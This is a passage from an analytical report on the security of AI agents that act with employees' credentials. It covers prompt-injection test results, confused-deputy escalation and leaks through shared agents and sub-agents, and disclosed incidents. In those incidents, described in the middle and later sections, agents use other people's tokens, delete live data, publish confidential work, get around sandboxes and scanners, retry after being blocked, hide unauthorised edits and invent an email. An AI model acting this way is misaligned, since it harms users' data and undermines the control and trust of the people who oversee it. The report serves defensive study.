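The participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to produce, advantages that a real outsider usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. That bound covers only the models and scenarios in the competition, and newer models have since done better. However, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate as attempts increased, so the participants showed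 no sign of running out of attacks.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much better result for newer models. Auto mode, a set of safeguards in Anthropic's coding agent, scans tool outputs for planted instructions and checks whether each action matches what the user wants. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare it with Auto-review, a similar mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, which it withheld from Anthropic, 10 times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or theft of sensitive data.

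None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded in Auto-review mode, and 19.03% succeeded in Codex's Full Access mode.

Anthropic paid for the test and published it in an announcement for its own product. The test used scenarios and attacks fixed in advance and the software versions available on 17 July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the announcement, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions.

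Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that was not among those reported. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on other Claude models than on OpenAI's, in which case this choice did not favour Anthropic. But an attacker targeting a company that uses Opus 5 would tune the attack on Opus 5, and the test did not include attacks tuned that way.

The test also gives little information about auto mode, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. With auto mode off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

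### Why a zero doesn't rule out new attacks

The 720 attempts are not independent, because they consist of ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If they were an independent random sample of the attacks a company will face, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.42% with 95% confidence, because $(1-0.0042)^{720} \approx 0.05$. If the runs of a scenario always came out the same way, the sample size would effectively be 72, and the limit would be about 4.1%.

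A larger sample would lower this limit but would not solve the main problem, which is that attackers don't choose at random from an existing set. They look for something new, keep what works and try again. Even a small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is about 63% for $p = 0.1\%$ and $k = 1{,}000$.

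Anthropic makes a similar point in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's safety tests, where it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The card also includes tests that give attackers many tries at each scenario. For coding, an automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. For browser use, the attacks came from professional testers. The results for Opus 5 with extended thinking were:

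| Setting | Tries per scenario | Tries that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, tool results scanned | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Browser, no added safeguards | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The attacker found a way through in about a third of the coding scenarios, despite a success rate of only 0.56%. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The browser rows are better evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs test, because there were attacks for auto mode to stop. For the older Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. But Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the zero result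 alongside OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that he would love to believe the claim but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he relayed a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that an attack on the agent in auto mode worked 80% of the time. Willison later corrected his description of the attack, because the model had run harmful code that it didn't recognise as harmful and had never followed instructions planted by the attacker. The attack counts against auto mode as a defence, but it doesn't contradict a result of zero for prompt injection.

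AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a proof of concept in which text planted in a third-party software library led coding agents to run an attacker's code when a user asked them to check the library for security problems. The attack worked on Claude Code in auto mode and on Codex in Auto-review mode. One of the models was Sonnet 5, which had a zero attack success rate in the Trajectory Labs test. The result shows that an attack from outside that test's fixed set could succeed against a model and mode that had withstood every attack in it, but a single proof of concept doesn't give a success rate or show that the test was wrong.

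### What the employee's honesty contributes

The engineer in the repository example and the user in Invariant Labs' demonstration both made sensible requests, as would an employee asking Copilot a work question. None of them broke a rule or meant to leak data. Each attack depended on the victim doing normal work, because the planted text has no effect until an agent reads it. A company can vet the engineer before giving her access to private code, but not everyone who might file a bug report or email her.

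An honest employee who noticed the leak would presumably report it, but attackers can make her less likely to notice by having the agent hide what it did. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer to the user gave no sign of it. Being more careful wouldn't necessarily help her either. As far as Ravia knew, no user action or administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak.

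If the agent used an impersonation token, the server's log would look the same as if the employee had leaked the code herself, so she could not use it to prove her innocence.

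## Can someone with less access borrow it by asking the agent?

Prompt injection depends on an agent treating a stranger's text as an instruction. A colleague who is allowed to use the agent has an easier route, because the agent is supposed to follow her instructions. If it can open files that she can't, she may be able to get their contents just by asking. This is much like the Tymshare case, where the customer entered a file name in a program designed to accept them from customers.

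### The salary request

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of a user who logs in to a company's agent and types "show me all employee salaries". She doesn't have permission to open the personnel database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks.

The paper records permissions as a set $R$ of pairs, where $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access $s_2$. A confused deputy occurs when the agent accesses a target for a user and

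$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

Here the target is the personnel database. The two conditions match the first two in Gallo's definition, except that they don't specify the operation. They would need to specify it to cover someone who may read a record but not change it.

The paper classes the salary request as a breach of "source authorization", its rule about whose instructions an agent may follow. But its formula for that rule only requires the source to be authenticated, and the user is, because she has logged in as herself. In the combined formula, the request fails because a separate rule on data isolation requires a permission between the user and the database. A company that checked only who was giving the instructions would release the salaries.

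A developer could instead tell the model, in its standing instructions, to discuss pay only with personnel staff. The user would then have to persuade the model to break the rule, as in the paper's example of a customer who tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the pricing algorithm. The agent's memory is another weak point. In another example, a malicious document leads an agent to save a note that Alice has temporary administrator rights to all databases. When Alice later asks for data, the agent treats the note as true, although nobody has changed her permissions. These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often such attempts succeed.

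Asking an agent also takes less knowledge than misusing the compiler did. Hardy's customer had to learn the name (SYSX)BILL, whereas an agent's user only describes what she wants and the agent finds the database. She might not realise she has asked for something restricted. For example, an employee who asks why her team's budget shrank could get an answer that includes her colleagues' pay.

### Agents that keep their builder's login

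Some employees build agents for their colleagues to use. The builder uses her own login to connect the agent to the systems it needs, and the program around the model stores the access tokens. When a colleague sends a question, the program attaches the builder's token to each tool call. The server checks the builder's rights and may never receive the colleague's name. If the builder is an administrator, the agent therefore has an administrator's rights even when a trainee is asking the question.

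*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells a scenario from an OpenID Foundation white paper. A chief financial officer sets up an agent in a Slack channel. The agent signs in with her credentials, which give it access to pay data, board papers and personnel systems. A junior analyst asks it for the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent retrieves budget spreadsheets, compensation plans and executive salary schedules, then posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's salary.

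Limiting the agent to the access of the person asking would prevent this, but would also rule out some useful agents. An agent that tells employees how much holiday they have left must read personnel records that most of them can't open. Tymshare's compiler also needed more access than its users, because it wrote usage statistics to a file they couldn't modify.

A shared agent can also leak data that nobody asked for if it carries information from one conversation into the next. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* describes a customer service agent that looks up one customer's balance and later mentions it to another customer. In a second example, an agent sees an administrator's password while debugging on Monday and uses it on Friday for an unrelated job. The paper adds that current benchmarks usually clear the agent's memory between tasks, so they can't detect either problem.

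The CFO's agent is hypothetical, and Kolhe works at Okta, which sells identity and access software. He supports the argument with four critical vulnerabilities from 2025, but none of them involved a colleague seeing restricted data in a channel. Three, including EchoLeak, used planted text to send data to an attacker's server. In the fourth, an attacker who knew only someone's email address could impersonate that person on ServiceNow's platform and run AI agents with the victim's rights. That flaw is relevant here because checking the asker's permissions doesn't help if the system misidentifies the asker. Kolhe explains the mechanism clearly but gives no figure for how many companies share agents that run on their builders' logins.

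### When other people can read the answer

Suppose the CFO asks for the salary figures herself, in the same channel. She is allowed to see them, but the agent's answer goes to everyone there.

| Who asks, and where | May the asker see the salaries? | May every reader see them? |
|---|---|---|
| The CFO, in a private message | yes | yes |
| The CFO, in the channel | yes | no |
| The analyst, in a private message | no | no |
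| The analyst, in the channel | no | no |

The server's check gives the same result in all four rows because it always uses the CFO's token. The second row isn't a confused deputy in Gallo's sense, since the requester has the right to the data. Checking the asker's rights would stop the analyst, but the CFO's question could still expose the salaries.

The data isolation rule covers this case. The agent may post an answer only if everyone who can read it is allowed to see the data in it. Formally, if $A$ is the set of readers and $d$ is the data, then $(d, a) \in R$ must hold for every $a \in A$. Kolhe writes the same condition as an intersection of permissions, $\bigcap_{a \in A} Priv(a)$. The intersection can be smaller than any single member's permissions. If one person in a channel can open payroll but not sales records, and another can open sales records but not payroll, the agent can't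 discuss either.

OAuth doesn't specify who will see the agent's answer. Kolhe points out that its designers had in mind an application that shows data to the person who authorised the access. An OAuth token can name an "audience", but this means the service that should accept the token. The file server has no information that the answer will go to a channel. The channel's membership can also change, so someone who joins next month may be able to scroll back to the salaries.

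An agent can also reveal something that isn't written in any of its sources. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines calendars, locations, emails and contacts to infer a relationship that isn't disclosed in any of them. A company's agent could do the same with tickets, messages and code changes. Checking each reader's access to each source would therefore miss some leaks.

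When a CFO uses an agent, the agent decides which salary figures to include and can post them in the wrong channel before she has seen them. A careless CFO could also paste salaries into the wrong channel herself, but she would be choosing what to paste.

### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts using Meta's AI support assistant, which helps people who can't log in. According to SecurityWeek, attackers got into many accounts "simply by asking" the assistant to link their own email address to someone else's account. They could then reset the password and log in.

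Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes videos in which attackers first used a VPN to appear to be in the same area as the target account. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant briefly displayed pro-Iranian images.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The total is probably a maximum. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, counts 37 users in that state and calls this an upper bound, because the real owners may have accessed some of the accounts.

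Meta says the assistant itself "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address supplied by the person asking belonged to the account. This is consistent with reports that attackers simply asked the chatbot, because the assistant took the request and other software sent the reset link without that check.

The case fits the formal definition well. An attacker had no right to receive a reset link for someone else's account, but Meta's system could send one and did so when the attacker asked. The attacker supplied both the account name and the email address, much as Hardy's customer supplied the name of the billing file.

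However, the assistant used Meta's own authority over Instagram accounts, not an employee's login. Anyone on the internet could contact it, which isn't true of most agents inside companies. The takeovers are therefore weak evidence of how often people misuse agents that run with employee credentials. They show that attackers can misuse an agent's authority on a large scale without first planting text or stealing a credential, and that a large technology company can take six weeks to find out. An internal help-desk agent that resets staff passwords would need the same check on who is asking and where the link goes.

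Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the links it had generated. It said it would fix the address check before relaunching it. That fix is a change to ordinary code and doesn't depend on making the model harder to manipulate. Even without the check, two-factor authentication protected users who had it turned on, because it requires proof of identity besides the password.

### How a summary becomes a payment

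The party that asks can also be another agent. Developers often have a main agent, or orchestrator, divide a job among sub-agents, which may have their own tools and credentials. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, mentioned earlier, the user's read-only limit disappears partway through six steps:

| Step | What happens | Where the read-only limit is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user authorises the main agent to summarise invoices from an inbox | In her request |
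| 2 | The main agent reads a message containing an outsider's text | In the main agent's context |
| 3 | The text asks for a payment | In the main agent's context, beside the outsider's text |
| 4 | The main agent passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent | Missing from what the sub-agent receives |
| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays | Missing |
| 6 | The payment service confirms who called, but can't tell that an email caused the payment | Missing |

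Prompt injection starts the process, but the fourth step leads to the payment. If the main agent could only read email, it could not pay anyone itself and got the payment made by asking an agent that could. In that case, the second agent is the confused deputy Hardy described.

Checking the payment against the user's own rights might not stop it. If she works in accounts, she may be allowed to pay invoices, so the payment would pass the check. It was wrong because she had asked only for a summary.

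The limits on a task can also be lost when no outsider is involved. Surapani and colleagues explain that a main agent may summarise the user's task and give a sub-agent only part of it. A user might ask for draft replies to customers who owe money, to be sent only after she has read them. If the main agent tells an email sub-agent to "reply to the customers who owe money", the sub-agent could send the replies straight away, using a valid credential and following its instruction correctly.

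This gets worse over time, because the user may change her mind or cancel the job after the main agent has handed it over, while the sub-agent's token remains valid. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that was acceptable as the first step of a task may not be acceptable as the fiftieth, after several hand-offs. Their invoice path is an illustration, though, and they don't measure how often agents lose a limit this way.

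### Why a sub-agent treats the instruction as the user's

A sub-agent typically starts with a new context. Claude Code puts the main agent's instruction where the user's message would normally go. Anthropic says this makes every task look fully authorised to the sub-agent.

An outsider's request can gain influence when one agent passes it to another. Suppose the main agent reads an email requesting a payment and rewrites the request as an instruction to a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives the instruction as a user's message, which models tend to give more weight than a document, and it may have no record of the email.

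A monitor that reads only the sub-agent's transcript can make the same mistake. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode compares tool calls with the user's messages, but inside a sub-agent the "user" is the main agent. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still detect that an agent chose the task and can block the hand-off.

The classifier runs again when the sub-agent finishes, in case planted text misdirected the sub-agent during the task. This second check reviews everything the sub-agent did, but it only adds a warning to the results, after any payment has already gone out. Anthropic's article gives error rates for the classifier as a whole, with no separate figure for hand-offs.

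### What popular agent frameworks check by default

Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether three widely used frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules in the MCP specification limit what a sub-agent can do. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions through planted text, and a compromised sub-agent.

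They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a language model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. These methods test whether anything would stop a harmful action if a model attempted one, not whether a model would attempt it.

By default, the three frameworks didn't protect against any of the four threats. None is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add the checks themselves. MCP did somewhat better, because its rules tie each token to a particular server and allow short-lived tokens. But the rules don't require an agent to narrow its authority when it passes work to another agent, and they don't record the chain of agents behind a request.

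The rules also protect only servers that follow them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that more than 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without authentication. Someone with less access wouldn't need to borrow an agent's credential to use those tools.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and checks each call. It gives every sub-agent a token limited to its own part of the task. They tested it in 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 when the main agent passed along its full credential, and 1.5 on average with the broker.

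The size of that contrast follows from the design of the simulation. The full credential permitted everything, and the sub-agents' tasks had an average size of 1.5, so a larger simulated company would have produced a larger contrast. The more useful result is that the broker enforced its limits under direct attack. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity, as the researchers had expected. They haven't tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the frameworks.

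The broker also depends on someone setting the limits correctly at the start. In the invoice example, it would stop the payment if the main agent's token allowed only reading, because an agent can't pass on a right it doesn't have. If the user had given the main agent a token that also covered payments, the agent could pass that right to the finance sub-agent, and the broker would approve the payment.

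## What do agents do with an employee's access when nobody attacks?

An agent can misuse an employee's access even when no outsider plants text for it to read and no colleague tries to use her permissions through it. The other three of the five sources of misuse are overreach, honest mistakes and a model with a goal of its own. Most of the public evidence comes from two AI developers' accounts of what went wrong when their own staff used agents. Those staff often test unreleased models and give them broad permissions, so the cases are better evidence of what can happen than of what happens in an ordinary office.

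### Deleting or stopping the wrong things

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project's code) from a shared server. In an example adapted from the log, probably from the same incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own computer, but her credentials also allowed the agent to delete the ones on the server.

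In another example from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. The log also includes an attempt to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live production database. Anthropic doesn't say what the engineer had asked for or whether the attempt did any damage.

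Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports similar cases from employees who used early versions of the model. One agent stopped everything an employee was running on the system, when only a single process that the agent had started appeared to be broken. Another destroyed changes a user had already made to her code.

Colleagues can lose work too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company gave only to selected partners, describes a researcher who asked an agent to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the agent ended all similar evaluations on the server, including other people's.

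In the largest near miss, during a long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't say what the employee wanted, so it is hard to tell whether the agent picked the wrong targets or chose a drastic fix for a real problem.

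In several of these cases, the employee described a result and the agent chose the target. Hardy's customer typed the name of the file that the compiler overwrote, but in these cases nobody named the other researchers' evaluations or the job with the similar name. The system allowed the actions because the agent's access covered the wrong target as well as the right one. An employee who cancels a job by hand could also cancel the wrong one, but she usually knows which job is hers.

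### Using credentials the employee didn't offer

Some agents looked for more access when they got stuck. In a case from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, an employee asked for a pull request on GitHub, but the agent wasn't logged in. Instead of asking her to log in, it searched an internal system, found a personal access token that another user had misplaced there, and used it, although it was aware that the token wasn't hers. GitHub would presumably have recorded the pull request under the token owner's name.

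Another agent needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It had broad permissions on the computer it was running on, and found a token there for the chat service Slack. It used the token to ask a Slack bot its question in a public channel. The harm was slight, but the employee's colleagues saw a message from her account that she hadn't written or approved.

These cases differ in whose authority the agent used. The Slack token gave it the employee's own rights, but the GitHub token gave it a colleague's, so limits on the employee's account would not have stopped it. Early versions of Mythos Preview got around the restrictions on their environment to obtain credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging, source code and Anthropic's API.

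An agent can also grant more access than an employee requested or expose the employee's credentials. When an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, an agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic says auto mode blocked this because the role didn't match the request. In an incident from Anthropic's log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. The company doesn't report any misuse of the token, but anyone who could read it there could have acted as the engineer.

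An agent can expose a credential just by reading it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a quality assurance engineer who told a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file that held the access token it needed. The file also held production passwords and credentials for an internal human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to the outside AI service that ran the model. Later, when the file was missing from a copy of the project, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords.

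The assistant needed one token and had been told where to find it, so this looks more like carelessness than an attempt to gain power. NordLayer, the security company whose monitoring product found the incident, didn't report any resulting theft. TechRadar also describes an employee who couldn't reach internal documents through the company's approved connection, so she asked an assistant for another way in, and it gave her one. The assistant did what she asked, but in doing so it helped her bypass a limit her employer had set.

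### Publishing internal work

Sharing a file with a colleague is an ordinary task, and posting it on a public website is often the easiest way to do it. In an example from Anthropic's log, an agent prepared a command to share a script for debugging by posting it on GitHub's service for code snippets. The user might have considered the script confidential. An early version of Mythos Preview did post code-related material publicly while preparing it for an employee, against the employee's intent.

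In a third case, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic says auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. The agent seems to have treated the two destinations as interchangeable because either would have made the report available, but the employee presumably cared who else could read it.

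OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem whose consequences the company couldn't reverse. In one evaluation, an internal model built to work alone for very long periods worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. The model had been instructed to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, and got around its sandbox to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries, several of which set records.

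The misuse here has mixed sources. As in prompt injection, the agent followed text written by outsiders, but the contest's organisers wrote it only to tell people how to enter. The agent had two sets of instructions in the same sequence of text and followed the wrong one, then overreached by breaking through a barrier to carry it out. OpenAI doesn't say whose GitHub access the model used, so this may not strictly be a case of inherited access.

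### Continuing after a refusal

According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their environment. The long-running model often kept trying, and it spent an hour finding a way to make the GitHub submission. In another session, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around it and told the user. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like these.

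OpenAI also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long sessions, and that training them to retain instructions helped. Some overreach may therefore happen because a limit the employee states at the start has less influence on the agent after hours of work. That training wouldn't help with the scanner, though, because the model had identified the block.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of these, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines under its owner's name, without a good reason. It also tried machines that belonged to other OpenAI employees, but couldn't get in. In another, it issued a command to stop every process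 it had the right to stop, but the command timed out and had no effect.

Employees at Anthropic have seen the same persistence. One told an agent to take only actions that read data. The agent needed information it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub, so it tried to post one, and when the system blocked it, it claimed the attempt was an accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes agents that were told not to repeat a request after a certain error but repeated it anyway. They understood the limit but decided that the goal mattered more, arguing in their reasoning that stopping would waste good results.

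In a few cases, early versions of Mythos Preview also hid what they had done, for instance by keeping unauthorised edits out of a project's history. Anthropic reports such cases in under 0.001% of interactions and found no clear ones with the final model. It is "fairly confident" that these models were trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means. It found no sign of an unrelated hidden goal, which concealment might otherwise suggest.

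### The PocketOS deletion

The most damaging of these cases happened at PocketOS, a small company that sells software for rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's live data and its backups. Ticong (2026) retells his account in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

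The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, it looked for a workaround instead of asking Crane. In an unrelated file, it found a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created the token for routine work with Railway's tools and didn't realise that it also gave access to production. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold live customer data. The deletion required no confirmation and also erased the backups.

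Customers arrived at some rental businesses to collect vehicles, but their booking records were missing. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment histories, calendar entries and emails.

This account comes from Crane, who had some reason to spread the blame because his own company had created the token. He blamed the agent, Cursor's controls, and Railway's broad tokens and backup arrangements. He also quoted the agent's explanation, "I guessed instead of verifying." That fits what happened, but it isn't reliable evidence of what caused the action, because a model asked to explain itself writes a plausible account from the transcript. Ticong mentions a similar scare in 2025, when the founder of SaaStr said that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database. Replit's chief executive later said the data had been restored.

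### Overreach or honest mistake?

Anthropic attributes the deleted branches, the uploaded token and the attempted migrations to overeager behaviour. But the agent deleted the branches because it misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds at least partly like an honest mistake. Many of the other cases also contain both:

| Case | What the agent may have got wrong | Where it went too far |
|---|---|---|
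| Old branches | Which branches the user meant | Chose a permanent deletion without asking |
| "Cancel my job" | Which job was the user's | Acted on a guess |
| GitHub pull request | Apparently nothing | Used a colleague's token |
| One evaluation to end | Perhaps how much its command would affect | Carried on despite warnings to be careful |
| PocketOS | Whether the volume held live data | Used a token from an unrelated file and deleted data unasked |

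The difference matters for prevention. The PocketOS data might have been saved if the agent had checked which system the volume belonged to. Better information would not have stopped the agent that used a colleague's token, because it had already identified whose token it was.

Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions and regularly found patterns associated with rule-breaking, security risk or concealment, even where the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. If Anthropic interprets those patterns correctly, the model often represented an action as forbidden while taking it, so those actions weren't honest mistakes. Anthropic looked at selected examples of bad behaviour, so the analysis doesn't show how common mistakes are overall.

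Overreach is hard to detect, even for a program built to do so. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions and ran auto mode's classifier on them. The classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the agent treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, when a reasonable colleague would probably have asked first.

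### Break-ins from test environments

Some widely reported incidents look similar but have a different cause. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* covers an advisory that Cert-In, India's computer emergency agency, issued on 15 October 2026. AI developers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation runs. The models got in with credentials and connection settings exposed in places such as public code repositories.

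No employee of those organisations had started the agents, given them a task or lent them a login. The agents were intruders using credentials they had found, so inherited access played no part. There was also no employee request to check their actions against. These incidents are evidence about how developers contain their tests and how companies store passwords, and they shouldn't count towards the risk of giving an agent an employee's access.

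Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview escaped from a secured test computer and sent a message to the researcher after a simulated user told it to try to do both. It then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Only the posting was overreach, and it happened in a test.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 in ordinary computer programs are closer to office work, although they didn't involve staff either. The testers deliberately gave the model impossible tasks. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, the model sometimes wrote the email itself, with invented information, and sent it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did this sort of thing more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged it.

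### Why the disclosures don't give a rate

Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" during its internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions. It doesn't say how many tasks its staff gave the model, so readers can't calculate a rate.

The company does give ceilings for some behaviour. Its automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, and unauthorised transfers of data in less than 0.0002%. The transfers mostly concerned confidential material that an agent had put on a web page for colleagues to read, without any malicious intent, on a service that outsiders could also reach. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long task can take hundreds. If each completion carried an independent chance of 0.01%, a session of 200 completions would include at least one attempt with probability

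$$1-(1-0.0001)^{200} \approx 2\%.$$

The real figure is probably below 2% of long sessions, because 0.01% of completions is an upper limit and attempts tend to cluster once an agent is stuck. But employers think in terms of tasks and employees, and 2% of long sessions would sound quite different to them from 0.01% of completions.

Anthropic also had a model grade customer sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. With auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Neither figure applies to agent sessions in general, because the sample included only flagged sessions from customers who had agreed to share their data.

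The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how closely it looks. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a monitor check about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code. By Opus 4.8, it was monitoring most internal traffic, so a rise in reported incidents between the two could have come entirely from the extra monitoring. The collection of 52 overeager actions includes only those that an employee refused at the time or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed, such as the deletion of a branch.

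Companies also choose which incidents to publish. Anthropic described its three blocked actions when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so they are cases in which auto mode worked. OpenAI wrote about its long-running model after it had added safeguards and restored access. Both companies deserve some credit for publishing embarrassing details, which few employers outside the industry have much reason to do. The PocketOS case is public because the founder posted about it. According to The Indian Express, none of the Indian organisations had detected the access to their systems, and they learned of it only because the AI developers found it in internal reviews. Access by an agent with an employee's valid login should be even harder to notice.

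The number of unreported cases could therefore be large or small, and nothing in these disclosures narrows it much.

### Has the behaviour declined?

Later models seem to overreach less in some respects. Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions were "significantly reduced" in Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, compared with the two previous Opus models. Opus 4.8 also bypassed restrictions less often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, except limits on network access, which it bypassed about as often. Employees still complained that it sometimes deleted files when the task arguably didn't require it. Anthropic adds that its staff used Opus 4.8 less before release than they had used Mythos Preview, which may explain why its worst incidents were milder.

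The models released in the following two months don't clearly continue the trend. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 behaved roughly as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, calls it Anthropic's most aligned model to date on an automated set of tests. During internal use, monitoring caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network limits and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic found such attempts in under 0.01% of the completions it checked, about as often as with Mythos 5, and says the model was trying to finish the user's task.

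In April, Anthropic gave the same ceiling of 0.01% for attempts by Mythos Preview to get around restrictions. The true rate could have tripled or fallen by 90% since then and still be below that ceiling. The tests give stronger evidence of improvement than the monitoring does, but tests can miss the problem. Anthropic ran 24 hours of safety checks on Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely, and the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in long sessions on real systems.

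The expected harm depends on how many tasks people give to agents, how often the agents overstep and how much damage they do when they overstep, so a lower rate of overstepping doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Anthropic says that even the early versions of Mythos Preview were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, yet they caused more serious incidents because they were more capable and staff trusted them with more.

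The OpenAI model that could work for longest also tried hardest to get past its limits. The company said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

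## How far does the employee's trustworthiness limit what the agent does?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has suggested that the employees whose agents deleted jobs or borrowed tokens meant any harm. They were vetted staff asking for ordinary work, and most people would still rather they used an agent than a stranger did. The trusted-insider argument is stronger. It holds that AI use inside a company is low risk because its users are vetted and accountable.

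### The argument at its strongest

The argument can run like this:

1. Software does serious harm inside a company mainly when someone uses it maliciously or carelessly.
2. A company vets its employees, knows who they are, and can discipline, dismiss or sue them.
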